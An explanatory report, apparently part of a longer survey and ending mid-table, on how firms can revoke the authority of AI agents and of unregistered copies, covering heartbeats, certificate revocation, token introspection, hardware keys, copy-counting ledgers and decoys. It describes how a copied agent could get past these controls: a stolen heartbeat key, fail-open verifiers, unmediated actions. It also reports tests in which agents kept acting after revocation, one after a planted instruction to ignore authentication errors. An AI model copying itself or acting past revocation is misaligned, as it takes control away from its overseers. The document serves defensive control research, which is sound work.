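This fails if the copy has the parent's heartbeat key, because it can then produce heartbeats itself. Deochake acknowledges that the scheme has no offline answer to this. Somebody has to reach every verifier and replace the parent's public key, so the firm is back to sending out revocation messages. The design may even make this case worse, because it gives tokens a long formal lifetime, such as 24 hours, and relies on the heartbeat to cut them off sooner. A copy with a stolen heartbeat key could keep using such a token for a day, whereas an ordinary token would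 have expired after an hour. Deochake proposes keeping the key in hardware that doesn't release it.

Cutting off a single sub-agent also looks doubtful. The parent is supposed to do this by not sending it heartbeats. But all the sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, and the verifier's check would not stop the excluded one from using a heartbeat passed on by another. It would be safer for the verifiers to block that sub-agent's credential directly, though they would first have to learn that it had been excluded.

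A heartbeat also shows only that the parent is running. If the parent starts to behave badly, it still signs heartbeats and its sub-agents keep their authority until someone notices and stops it.

### Timers in the agent and timers at the verifier

A developer can also build the timer into the agent, so that the program quits when no signal has arrived for some time. Unlike a verifier's timer, this ends the agent's ability to run as well as its authority. If the purchasing agent had such a timer and the copy kept it, the timer would stop the copy from emailing suppliers' sales desks, which no verifier can do.

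A built-in timer works only on copies that keep it, and whoever controls the server a copy runs on can remove it. In the 2026 replication tests, agents installed a model and a program on each new machine, and a copy made that way would have a timer only if the agent had included one. A timer is therefore weakest against deliberate copies, which is where the principal needs it most. It is most useful against accidents, such as an employee starting a second instance for a trial and forgetting about it.

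In one of Deochake's tests, a worker agent received a malicious instruction to ignore all authentication errors and continue. When the only safeguards were in the agent's own software, it made 20 more tool calls after revocation. When verifiers checked for a heartbeat, the agent still tried to continue, but all ten of its attempts failed. This was a single demonstration with one small model, but the result should hold for stronger models because the verifier's check doesn't depend on what the agent decides to do. An agent would need a valid heartbeat or a flaw in the verifier to get past it.

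A verifier's timer needs an accurate clock. If the clock is behind, old heartbeats look fresh. In Deochake's test, a lag of 30 seconds stretched the window from 40 seconds to 70. If the clock is ahead, the verifier refuses legitimate agents too early. Deochake considers clocks more reliable than networks, since ordinary time synchronisation keeps them within a tenth of a second. That seems right for a supplier's data centre but less so for isolated equipment, where Deochake proposes counting heartbeats instead of seconds.

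### What stopping by default costs

A verifier that receives no fresh heartbeat can't distinguish between a revoked agent and a broken cable. If it *fails closed*, meaning it refuses the request, a broken cable will stop a legitimate agent from working. Deochake acknowledges that, with the recommended settings, a healthy group of agents would freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats, and that this would be unacceptable for critical work.

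An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in October 2025 shows how a failure in one system can cause leases to lapse in another. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, customers and other AWS services couldn't connect to one of its databases in Northern Virginia for more than two and a half hours. The system that manages the physical servers there holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depended on the database, so the leases began to lapse. AWS couldn't start new programs on a server without a lease, but programs already running there continued, because a lapsed lease doesn't stop a running program unless someone has arranged for it to do so.

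After the database recovered, so many servers needed new leases at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and engineers took another three hours to restore all the leases. Meanwhile, some machines in Amazon's data-warehouse service had been unable to refresh their expiring credentials. Repair software tried to replace those machines with new servers, but AWS couldn't start new servers at the time. The last affected customers got their service back more than a day after the database had recovered. A company with thousands of agents on short leases could face the same rush of renewals after an outage.

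During the same incident, the AWS service that issues temporary credentials returned errors or responded slowly for 88 minutes. An agent with ten-minute tokens could have lost its authority in that time. To ensure that the agent could keep working through a complete failure of that length, the firm would have to let credentials work for 88 minutes after the last renewal. A copy making 10 requests a second could then send 52,800 requests after the firm had decided to revoke its authority. If a scheme relies only on the absence of a signal, a revoked copy can keep acting for as long as the scheme allows for outages.

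Deochake offers several ways to reduce false refusals. A grace period widens the window by ten seconds for each additional missing heartbeat it allows. The parent can also sign heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection, but sub-agents that already hold them could use them after the parent has stopped. Deochake says verifiers can switch to a new key to prevent this, but then they need the network connection that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Sending each heartbeat by two routes doesn't widen the window. In a simulation where one message in ten went missing, it cut false refusals from 0.15% to 0.01% of attempts, though it doesn't help if the sender is down.

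If a person has to send the heartbeat, that person's absence has the same effect as an outage. Suppose a manager at the firm has to confirm that the purchasing agent may continue. If the manager leaves at five on Friday and returns at nine on Monday, the agent needs a 64-hour window to work through the weekend, and a copy could make 2.3 million requests in that time. A server could send the signal instead, but that would show only that the server was running, and the agent would carry on even if nobody was supervising it.

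The firm can avoid some of this by setting different windows for different actions. Parakhin suggests something similar, with stricter revocation for financial operations than for bulk updates to customer records. The suppliers could keep answering the purchasing agent's price queries for an hour after the last heartbeat but stop taking its orders after a minute. A short outage would then delay orders, but the agent could still compare prices.

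## Revocation lists and status checks

At noon in the purchasing example, the firm wants suppliers to refuse the agent's token immediately, without waiting for it to expire. Every supplier that accepts the token therefore has to learn from the issuing service that it has been revoked. Suppliers can keep a list of revoked credentials or ask the issuer about each credential when someone presents it. Web browsers have long used both methods to check websites' certificates, and researchers have measured how well they worked.

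### How the web revokes certificates

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, in which a *certificate authority* (CA) vouches that a public key belongs to the site. Anyone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The site's owner can ask the CA to revoke the certificate sooner, but *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome et al., 2015) points out that this has no effect unless the CA distributes the revocation and browsers check for it.

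The oldest method is the *certificate revocation list*, whose format is defined in the internet standard RFC 5280. The CA signs and publishes a file with the serial number of each revoked certificate, the time of revocation and sometimes a reason. Every certificate is supposed to give the address of the list where its number would appear if it were revoked. The browser downloads that list and looks for the number before opening the web page. Most lists expire in less than a day, and the browser then needs a new one. These downloads can be large. In 2015 the list for the median certificate was 51 kilobytes long, and one of Apple's was 76 megabytes.

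With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser queries the CA about a single certificate and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is small, but waiting for it delays the page, and the CA learns which site the visitor is about to open. A browser may also reuse an answer for as long as the CA allows, typically several days, so a revoked certificate can be accepted for longer than it would be with a daily list.

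Websites can remove most of the delay by *stapling*, which means fetching the CA's signed answer themselves and sending it with the certificate. But whoever runs the server decides whether to staple, so an impostor with a stolen key would leave the answer out. Browsers are supposed to refuse a stricter kind of certificate, called Must-Staple, if it arrives without an answer. Few sites used stapling of any kind in 2015. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, rejected all requests for Must-Staple certificates from May 2025, according to the timetable reproduced in Helme's *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*.

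In the newest method, the browser's maker collects the certificate authorities' revocation lists, compresses them and sends the result to every browser in advance. The browser then checks each certificate against its own copy.

| Method | Who supplies the information | What the browser does | If the information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | The CA | Downloads the list and searches it | Most browsers accept the certificate |
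| OCSP | The CA | Asks about one certificate | Most browsers accept the certificate |
| Stapled answer | The CA signs it and the website delivers it | Reads it during the connection | The browser tries another method or none |
| List held by the browser | The browser's maker, from the CAs' lists | Searches its own copy | The browser misses revocations since its last update |

### Heartbleed

In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read private keys from a server's memory. A theft would rarely have shown up in the server's logs, so the owners of vulnerable sites had to assume their keys had been stolen. After repairing the software, they had to create a new key, get a new certificate and have the old one revoked.

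Many owners did only part of this. Mutton (2014), in *Certificate revocation*, reported for the internet monitoring company Netcraft that CAs revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the first week. But Liu, Tome and colleagues cite a finding that only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked a certificate had done so within a month of the announcement. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* reported that 14% of affected sites had taken all three steps. Another 5% had obtained a new certificate for the old key, so a thief with that key could still impersonate them.

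The bottleneck seems to have been people rather than the CAs' machinery, because most CAs signed a new list every day but the number of revocations fell each weekend. A firm that discovers a copy of its agent on a Friday evening might have the same problem.

By March 2015 more than 8% of all unexpired certificates were on a revocation list, up from just over 1% before Heartbleed, which caused most of the increase. To test whether browsers checked for revocation, Liu, Tome and colleagues ran 244 test cases, with different kinds of revoked certificates and missing revocation data, on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser, in its default settings, rejected every certificate it should have. None of the phone browsers they tested checked at all. Android's browsers requested stapled responses but accepted the certificate even when the response was "revoked".

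Chrome relied mainly on a list that Google compiled and limited to 250 kilobytes. The list contained 41,105, or 0.35%, of the 11.5 million revocations the researchers had collected. Google also removed some entries early, typically about six months before the certificate expired.

About one in a thousand certificates had no usable address for either a revocation list or an OCSP server, so nobody could revoke them.

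### Failing open

RFC 5280 calls a certificate's status "undetermined" when the browser can't get an answer, but doesn't specify what the browser should do next. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* describes two possibilities. The browser can "hard fail" and treat the certificate as invalid, or "soft fail" and treat it as valid. These are the same as *failing closed* and *failing open*. In the 2015 tests, every browser except Internet Explorer failed open when the status of a website's own certificate was unavailable.

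Browser makers had a commercial reason to fail open. If a CA's server is down, a browser that fails closed can't open the page, while a rival that skips the check can, so users will blame the browser that fails closed. But someone who impersonates a website has to intercept the visitor's connection, for instance on a shared wireless network, and can usually block the OCSP query from the same position. A browser that fails open will then accept the revoked certificate. Some browser developers concluded that live checks added no real security and stopped making them.

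Liu, Tome and colleagues thought browsers should fail closed instead, because angry customers would push CAs into running more reliable servers. Browser makers objected that every CA's server would become a single point of failure and a tempting target. The researchers replied that ordinary methods for distributing web content could spread the load. The browser makers' view prevailed, and CAs have since been abandoning live checks.

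### Away from live checks

Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. A CA that doesn't record visitors' queries could still store them by accident, or a government could compel it to collect them. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. By then the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers set rules for certificates, had made OCSP optional and required CAs to publish revocation lists, as Heise's *Schedule published* reports.

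Firefox now relies mostly on a list of its own. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a compact encoding of all the revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs, about four million at the time. The CAs' lists came to 300 megabytes, whereas a Firefox user downloads an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Mozilla turned this on for all desktop users with version 137. Firefox stopped making OCSP queries in version 142 for domain-validated certificates, which a CA issues after checking only that the applicant controls the domain. Android users got the new list with version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025).

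The compression relies on filters, which store a set in very little space but occasionally match something that isn't in it. In 2015, Liu, Tome and colleagues suggested that a browser could use one filter and confirm any match against the CA's full list. Mozilla uses two filters in succession, so the browser can check whether a certificate has been revoked without contacting anyone.

Mozilla, a competitor, says that Chrome's list still covered only about 1% of revocations in 2025, which fits the trend since 2015. Google's approach depends on someone being able to pick out the revocations that matter. Mozilla argues that nobody can do this reliably, because about half of all revocations come without a reason and the reasons CAs give are often ambiguous. A shared list of revoked agents would have the same problem, since a firm might not want to admit that it had lost control of one.

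The industry is also making certificates expire sooner, which reduces the need for revocation. A CA/Browser Forum ballot (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 in stages. The limit dropped to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). Revocation lists should get shorter too, since a revoked certificate has to stay on the list only until it expires.

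Revocation checking has improved a great deal since Heartbleed, at least in Firefox, but it is still slow compared with how fast an agent can act. Firefox updates its list every 12 hours. If the suppliers updated theirs as often, a copy making 10 requests a second could send 432,000 requests between updates. The purchasing agent's ten-minute token would expire long before the updated list arrived.

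### Revoking an agent's token

OAuth, the standard behind the purchasing agent's tokens, has a revocation procedure, RFC 7009, that lets a program holding a token ask the issuer to cancel it. The copy has no reason to ask, but the firm can cancel the longer-lived secret through the original, since both hold the same one. This prevents any further renewals. Access tokens already in use may keep working, depending on how the suppliers check them.

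Many access tokens are self-contained. The supplier checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer, so it doesn't find out if the token has been revoked. With *token introspection*, OAuth's equivalent of OCSP, the supplier instead sends the token to the issuer and asks whether it is still active. If the supplier does this for every request, the revocation window shrinks to almost nothing. If it reuses each answer for a minute to save time, a copy making 10 requests a second can get at most 600 through after the revocation. With a self-contained token that has ten minutes left, the copy could get 6,000 through.

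Introspection has the same disadvantages as OCSP (delay, load and lost privacy), but they seem less serious here. The firm may run the issuing service itself or have a contract with the company that does, and a delay of a tenth of a second matters less when placing an order than when opening a web page.

Failing open is probably less dangerous too, because the supplier contacts the issuer over its own connection, which a copy running at some other provider can't normally block. But if an attacker overloaded the issuer with traffic, or the issuer had an ordinary outage, a supplier that fails open would accept every revoked token until the issuer recovered. For orders of any size the supplier should fail closed, although this can freeze agents, the problem Deochake warned about with heartbeats.

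A firm may have given one agent dozens of tokens for different services. Global Token Revocation, a proposed addition to OAuth, would let the firm cancel everything issued for one user with a single request. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) note in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that the proposal distinguishes between accepting such a request and completing it, and allows for a message when the cancellation is complete. That message would confirm only that the issuer has updated its own records, not that every service has stopped accepting the tokens. Under RFC 7009, too, a cancellation may reach some servers later than others.

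### When the message arrives but the gateway stays open

An issuer can also send out revocations without waiting for anyone to ask. Liu, Yu and Zhang used 16 rented servers to test how this can fail. Eight of the servers were *gateways*, verifiers that stand between an agent and its tools and remember which agents have permission. The issuer sent each revocation to two receivers, each responsible for passing it on to four gateways.

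The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working. The receiver accepted the revocation, stored it and confirmed delivery, but its four gateways never received it. Of the 225 test calls, 112 were assigned to these gateways, which allowed them all. Each of those calls created a real file or database record. The result was the same in each of 30 rounds and when the researchers repeated the whole experiment on new servers. Once they restored the link, no calls got through.

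The faulty receiver served half the gateways, so the proportion of 112 in 225 reflects the layout and isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails. The experiment matters because the issuer's records were identical whether all eight gateways had blocked the agent or only four had. No alarm that depends only on the issuer's and receivers' records can distinguish these two cases.

Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore want each gateway to confirm that it has blocked the agent, and a separate check of the file store or database to confirm that nothing has changed since. They compared three rules on eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating a stored message as proof of completion gave the wrong answer in the other seven. Waiting for confirmation from every gateway was still wrong in five, mostly because an action had gone through anyway or nobody had yet checked for one. The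 full rule got all eight right, as expected, since the researchers had designed the rule and the cases together.

They also tried a live agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and revoked its permission just after its first action. When the block reached the gateway, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateway refused them all. When the block reached only the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or data 145 times. Most of the difference in calls is presumably because an agent gives up when it keeps getting refused. The agent was bad at its tasks, so these numbers are a poor guide to what a more capable one would do.

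In the purchasing example, a confirmation from the issuer at 12:01 is therefore not enough. The firm also needs an answer from each supplier, and may need to check the suppliers' order books. Even then, the full rule covers only gateways registered in advance. If the firm has forgotten about a supplier, that supplier's confirmation won't be listed as missing.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow

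In the schemes described so far, the issuer creates every token and so has a record of what it might have to cancel. A *macaroon* is a token that its holder can restrict and pass on without contacting the issuer. If the purchasing agent wants a helper to buy printers for no more than $500, it can add those two conditions to its own macaroon and give the result to the helper.

The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier *n*, and calculates a signature with a one-way function *H*:

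*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, *n*).

To add a condition *c*₁, the holder uses the existing signature as the key for the next one:

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁).

The helper receives *n*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. It can add another condition in the same way, but it can't remove *c*₁, because that would require *s*₀, which it can't compute from *s*₁. A verifier that knows *K* repeats the calculation, compares the result with the signature it received and checks that the request meets every condition.

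This is useful for agents, which can give each helper only the permissions it needs without calling the issuer, but it makes selective revocation harder. All macaroons descended from the original contain *n*, so putting *n* on a revocation list cancels them all, including any the issuer has no record of. To cancel only one helper's macaroon, verifiers need a way to tell it from the others. The purchasing agent could add a label such as "helper 3" as a condition, and verifiers could refuse any macaroon with that label, but someone must have recorded which helper got which label.

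Narrowing also does not restrict a copy that has the original macaroon. The copy in the example took all the agent's files, so it would have *s*₀ and could ignore every restriction the agent had placed on its helpers. The issuer can partly guard against this by adding its own condition requiring each request to come with a recent approval from a named service. The firm could then stop the whole family by having that service withhold approval. However, this requires another live check, which the design was meant to avoid.

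### What copying changes

Revocation lists identify credentials, not programs, so if a firm revokes credentials that its purchasing agent shares with a copy, neither can use them. The firm may hesitate to revoke them if it isn't sure that a copy exists.

To avoid an interruption, the firm could give the original new credentials before revoking the old ones, but the copy would go on ordering until the old ones are revoked. The firm also has to replace the signing key, not just the token and the secret, or it will make the same mistake as the websites that got a new certificate for a stolen key after Heartbleed. If whoever made the copy can still get into the original's server, the copy will soon have the new credentials too.

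The list also misses any credential the copy acquired for itself before noon, such as a second token or a separate account with a supplier, because the firm can list only the credentials it knows about. This is less of a problem if the issuer has recorded which credentials were derived from which, since it can then revoke a credential along with all those derived from it.

A supplier that never checks for revocations is in the position of the phone browsers of 2015, however quickly the firm acts.

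### Lists of approved agents

A supplier can accept every agent except those on a list of revoked ones (a *deny-list*), or refuse every agent except those on a list of approved ones (an *allow-list*). The web uses both. Each browser or operating system comes with a short allow-list of the CAs it trusts at the highest level, and the only way to revoke one is to remove it from the list. Apple's desktop system had 222 such CAs in 2014. An allow-list for ordinary websites would be enormous because it would have to contain every certificate in use, while a deny-list needs only the revoked ones.

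| Situation | Supplier with a deny-list | Supplier with an allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| The copy uses the original's credential, and the supplier's list is current | Refuses both programs | Refuses both programs |
| The copy uses a valid credential that the firm doesn't know about | Accepts the copy | Refuses the copy |
| The supplier's list is a day old | Accepts agents revoked since then | Accepts agents removed since then, and refuses new ones |
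| The supplier has lost its list | Accepts everyone, unless it fails closed | Refuses everyone |

The second row, where the firm doesn't know what to revoke, is the main argument for an allow-list. The argument holds only if the firm controls what goes on the list. If the supplier automatically adds any agent that presents a valid token from the firm, the copy can get itself approved.

An allow-list is just as vulnerable to the failure that Liu, Yu and Zhang demonstrated, because a gateway that doesn't receive the message to remove an agent will continue to accept that agent. The supplier can limit this by treating its list as expired after a few minutes without an update, but this risks turning away legitimate agents during an outage.

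Whether an allow-list is practical depends mostly on how many agents a supplier deals with and how often they change. A supplier with a few hundred business customers could ask each one to name its purchasing agents. This gets harder if a customer's agent starts dozens of short-lived helpers an hour, each of which needs approval before it can act. An online shop that sells to the public can't use an allow-list without turning away new customers, so the copy could shop there as a new customer with the $5,000 in the wallet.

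## Machine-bound keys and ledgers that count copies

The copy in the purchasing example could order from suppliers because it had the original's credential files. A firm can prevent this by keeping the agent's key in a chip that never releases it. It can instead keep a record, outside the agent, of which copies exist and what each may do, since copying the program adds nothing to that record.

### A key that stays in the machine

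Many laptops, phones and servers have a chip, or a protected part of the processor, that creates a private key and never releases it. A program can send data to the chip and get a signature back, but it can't read the key. People already use such keys as *passkeys* to log in to websites without a password. Passkeys don't suit agents, because the user has to do something at every login, such as touch a fingerprint sensor.

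*Agent Authenticator* adapts passkeys to agents. A separate program, the authenticator, runs outside the agent's user account and manages a different hardware key for each service. A person at the firm uses their own passkey to sign a *mandate*, which lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there and when the permission ends. The agent then logs in as follows:

1. The service sends a random number that it will accept only once.
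2. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers the service and the action.
3. The hardware signs the random number, the service's address, the action and a counter that increases every time.
4. The service checks the signature with the public key it stored at registration, and issues a short-lived token that works only together with the hardware key.

The address comes from the live connection and not from the agent, so a malicious web page can't trick the agent into logging in to an impostor.

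If the firm and its suppliers had used this design, the copy would have reached the other provider with the program, the mandate and perhaps a token, but without the key needed to use them. Suppliers would have refused its first order, even though nobody at the firm knew about the copy.

The counter is a safeguard in case someone does extract the key. Two programs using one key will eventually present the same number, and the service then revokes the credential. Like refresh token rotation, this doesn't work if the original has stopped running, because the numbers keep rising as usual.

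Nobody has built a full version of the design, and current practice is far from it. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or access tokens. It also describes Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole developers' publishing tokens in 2025 and 2026 and used them to publish itself in software packages the victims maintained. The worm could do this because the tokens worked from any machine.

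### What attestation proves

A supplier can't tell from a signature whether the key that made it is in a chip or in a file. *Attestation* is a statement, signed by the hardware, about where the key is or what software the machine is running. The supplier can trace the hardware's signature back to its manufacturer. The supplier may want to know about the software as well because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model. To describe the software, the hardware computes a *measurement*, a short number derived from the code. If anyone alters the code, the number changes.

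*Agent Authenticator* sorts the possibilities into four levels:

| Level | Where the key is | What the supplier learns about the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In ordinary software | Nothing |
| 1 | In the operating system's key store, or replaced by an identity from the cloud provider | Little |
| 2 | In a security chip | Nothing beyond the key's location |
| 3 | In a protected environment that also isolates the agent's program | The measured software matches an approved version |

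A developer's laptop typically reaches level 2, where the supplier knows which machine signed an order but not which program on it requested the signature.

Even at level 3, a measurement identifies a program, not a particular instance of it. Two identical copies have the same measurement, so a key service that gives a key to any environment with the right measurement would give one to each copy, and somebody still has to keep count of the copies. The measurement also stays the same when an agent reads a malicious instruction and starts following it, because the code hasn't changed.

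### Using the key without taking it

An agent that still controls the original machine can request signatures without extracting the key. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) therefore calls hardware protection necessary but not sufficient. It describes an existing open-source tool that passes an agent's requests to the hardware without checking their purpose, so the hardware signs a malicious instruction that reaches the tool.

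The mandate limits the damage, and the firm can also require a person to use their phone to approve certain actions, such as every order above $500. Each approval covers one action, so the agent can't reuse it, though *Agent Authenticator* concedes that people may stop reading the requests carefully. The authenticator also refuses programs that it didn't launch itself. On most desktop systems this is only a software check, and someone with administrator rights can defeat it.

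A copy elsewhere could still place orders if the original requested signatures for it. But the copy would then depend on a server that the firm rents and can shut down, which is much better for the firm than having to search for an unknown machine.

### Dividing a budget between copies

Some firms will want their agents to copy themselves, to do more work or to test changes to their code. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang propose a way to allow this without multiplying the agent's authority.

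In their example, an agent may spend 100 units and run as a single instance. It produces two successors, each with harmless changes. If the firm checks each successor separately, it finds nothing wrong and gives each the parent's permissions. Together they can now spend 200 units and run as two instances. They may also be able to combine their permissions. If one can read sensitive data and the other can send messages outside the firm, together they can leak the data, although nobody authorised either to do so.

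Zhu and Wang's solution is a ledger outside the agents' control, with a separate entry for each copy or new version. When an agent forks, the ledger retires the parent and divides the parent's remaining budget among the children, all in one transaction. Suppose the parent has already spent 25 units:

| Event | Spent so far | Parent has left | Child A has left | Child B has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
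| The firm grants 100 units | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| The parent spends 25 | 25 | 75 | – | – |
| The parent forks | 25 | Retired | 45 | 30 |
| Child A spends 20 | 45 | Retired | 25 | 30 |

Every row adds up to 100. If *B* is the original grant, *d* is everything the family has spent, and *b*₁ to *bₙ* are the amounts that the *n* active copies have left, then the ledger ensures that

*d* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *bₙ* ≤ *B*,

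however many times the copies fork.

In the version Zhu and Wang tested, each permission can go to only one child. This would have prevented the double purchase by two helpers in Zhou and Zhang's example. Each permission also covers a complete action, such as sending a certain kind of data to a certain recipient, so two copies can't combine partial permissions to carry out that action.

The verifier checks a copy's entry and deducts the cost in the same transaction. A new version can't approve itself, because approval has to come from someone the version's proposer doesn't control.

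### Cutting off descendants and restoring old versions

Each copy's entry lists all its ancestors. To revoke an agent and its descendants, the firm permanently marks the agent's entry as *cut*. The verifier then refuses any copy that has a cut ancestor. Retiring a parent during a fork doesn't revoke its children.

The firm can cut off an offline descendant without finding it or sending it anything, because the verifier will refuse its next request. Deochake's heartbeats also cut off descendants that nobody can find, but only after a delay of up to 40 seconds. The ledger has no such delay, but the verifier must check it for every new request and refuse the request if it can't, so an outage would stop every agent.

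Firms often restore an old version of an agent after a bad update. If the agent's permissions depend only on the contents of its files, this also restores permissions that the firm has since revoked and money that the agent has since spent. Zhu and Wang avoid this by giving every entry a new serial number, even if the files are identical to earlier ones. The restored program counts as a new descendant of the version it replaces and can receive only what that version has left. In one test, an agent had used all but 10 units of its budget, and its successor could spend only those 10.

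To keep using a program after revoking its family's authority, the firm must issue an entirely new grant. It can do so only when the ledger lists no active copies of the agent.

### What the ledger tests covered

Zhu and Wang fixed 32 test decisions in advance, of which the system should allow 14 and refuse 18. In 24 of them, an agent changes one of six components, such as its code, model or memory rules. Some changes are harmless or reduce the agent's permissions, while others would increase its permissions or weaken the controls. The other eight decisions involve forks, revoked ancestors, restored versions and similar events. Zhu and Wang ran every case through two interfaces, and all 64 replays gave the expected answer. They also killed the program at 16 points while one version was handing over to the next, and it always recovered with exactly one version active.

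For comparison, they applied four simpler rules to the same 32 cases:

| Rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Accept any request from a session that is still open | 14 |
| Refuse any program whose files have changed | 18 |
| Revoke along recorded delegations only | 23 |
| Check each copy separately against the parent's limits | 29 |
| Use the full ledger | 32 |

Checking each copy separately does nearly as well as the ledger, but it makes three mistakes, including the duplicated budget. The rules compared with the ledger are simplified ones that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, not rival products. They also designed the ledger and the test cases, so its perfect score shows little more than that the program works as intended.

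The tests used scripted commands, and no AI agent tried to get past the verifier. The ledger was a file on one machine, so the results don't show whether several servers could keep it consistent. Zhu and Wang also tried the ledger with one modified program from each of two public projects on self-modifying agents. The verifier accepted the new version and refused the old one, but they ran it alongside those systems rather than building it into them.

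The prototype doesn't check whether the program making a request holds a key, which is its most important gap in dealing with an unregistered copy. Zhu and Wang assume that whoever deploys the system will add this check. If the check relied on an ordinary key file, the purchasing agent's copy could pass as the original and spend from the original's entry. Together they still couldn't spend more than the original had left, but the verifier couldn't tell them apart. A hardware key would fill this gap, but the ledger would still be needed for counting, which attestation can't do.

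### Proving that nothing more will happen

Cutting an agent's entry blocks its new requests, but earlier ones may still arrive. In Zhu and Wang's companion paper, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a queued message outlasted the revocation. Checking each service for waiting messages doesn't rule this out, because a message can be travelling between two services when neither has one waiting.

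Zhu and Wang therefore set out what a principal needs before concluding that revoked authority can cause no further protected action:

1. A ledger retires the authority, so that nobody can grant anything new under it, and fixes the list of messages already sent.
2. Each service puts up a *fence*, after which it refuses every action that relies on the retired authority.
3. Each service gives a receipt for every relevant action it accepted before its fence went up.
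4. Every message on the list has exactly one recorded end: a known service accepted it, a fence stopped it, or it expired.

A program then combines the services' reports and gives one of three results. For the purchasing agent, they would look like this:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The retired authority can cause no new protected action | Every supplier has put up its fence and accounted for earlier orders |
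| Not quiescent | The reports reveal something that can still act | An order is waiting in a supplier's queue and could still go through |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | A supplier hasn't replied |

The program never treats silence as success, however long it waits.

All 17 test cases gave the expected result. Six ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate, while the other six tested different points. The fence also held after a restart and against a process acting on what it had read from the ledger before the revocation. The tests did not involve any outside service.

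"Quiescent" doesn't mean the agent has stopped running. Orders a supplier accepted before its fence was in place remain valid. Like Liu, Yu and Zhang's confirmations, the result covers only the services on the principal's list.

Today the usual answer would probably be "indeterminate". If a supplier offers no fence, no expiry and no way to ask about pending orders, an outside observer can't tell whether an order is still waiting. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can always give the right answer in that situation.

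### Agents with more than one principal

Suppose the purchasing agent also buys for a sister company, which has given it separate permission. If the firm withdraws its permission, the agent should stop buying for the firm but keep working for the sister company.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat permissions as a network of links leading from principals to agents and from those agents to their helpers. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a principal. If *G* is the network, reach(*G*) is the set of agents with such a path, and *e* is the link that somebody withdraws, then the agents that should lose their authority are

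reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

which means those that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it.

One simpler rule is to revoke the agent and everything below it, but this would interrupt the sister company's purchases. Another is to revoke only within the firm's own systems, but this would miss a helper at another company whose authority came entirely from the firm.

Liu, Yu and Jiang compared the rules on 25 workflow set-ups, running each 20 times. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had authority from elsewhere. Their rule preserved that agent every time, whereas revoking everything below the withdrawn link never did. The rule confined to one organisation missed at least one agent in all 880 withdrawals that should have affected another organisation. These results follow from the definitions of the rules. A more informative result is that 13 of the 25 set-ups produced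 a shared agent, although the researchers chose the workflows.

If the firm and the sister company withdraw permission at the same time, a system that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately finds both times that the agent still has the other company's permission. The agent then keeps its authority even though both companies have withdrawn permission. In randomly generated networks, this method missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21% of batches.

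Withdrawing one link is appropriate when a contract ends, but not when somebody has copied the agent's key, because the sister company is then exposed too. Liu, Yu and Jiang accept that a stolen key may call for revoking everything the agent holds, and they leave it to other systems to deliver the revocation to everyone who needs it.

### What an unregistered copy can still do

Hardware keys and ledgers both depend on *complete mediation*, meaning that every action the principal wants to control must pass through a verifier that checks it. Zhu and Wang put this first in their list of assumptions. Suppose that the firm's main suppliers require both a hardware key and a valid ledger entry. The copy at the other provider has neither a key nor an entry, but it can still do a good deal:

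| What the copy tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Order from one of the main suppliers | The supplier refuses |
| Order from a supplier that still accepts an ordinary key from the copied files | The supplier accepts until the firm revokes that key |
| Buy from a shop as a new customer, using the $5,000 | Works if the wallet's key was among the copied files |
| Email a supplier's clerk and claim to be the firm | Depends on whether the clerk checks |
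| Read the copied price list, compare prices or start further copies | No verifier is involved |

The ledger would show none of this, because it counts only copies that have requested authority. An unregistered copy that never contacts a verifier doesn't appear in it, so a firm whose ledger shows one active agent can't conclude that only one exists.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks usable but gives access to nothing, so anyone who tries it sets off an alarm. If the firm left one among the purchasing agent's files, an unregistered copy might reveal itself by using it.

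Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on AI agents that were trying to export records from a mock service. In a first trial, a model with 9.7 billion parameters found a real key that Ghifiardi had deliberately left exposed, and it never touched the decoys nearby. Ghifiardi then put a decoy in the place of the real key and ran 60 sessions with a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service revoked the agent |
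|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
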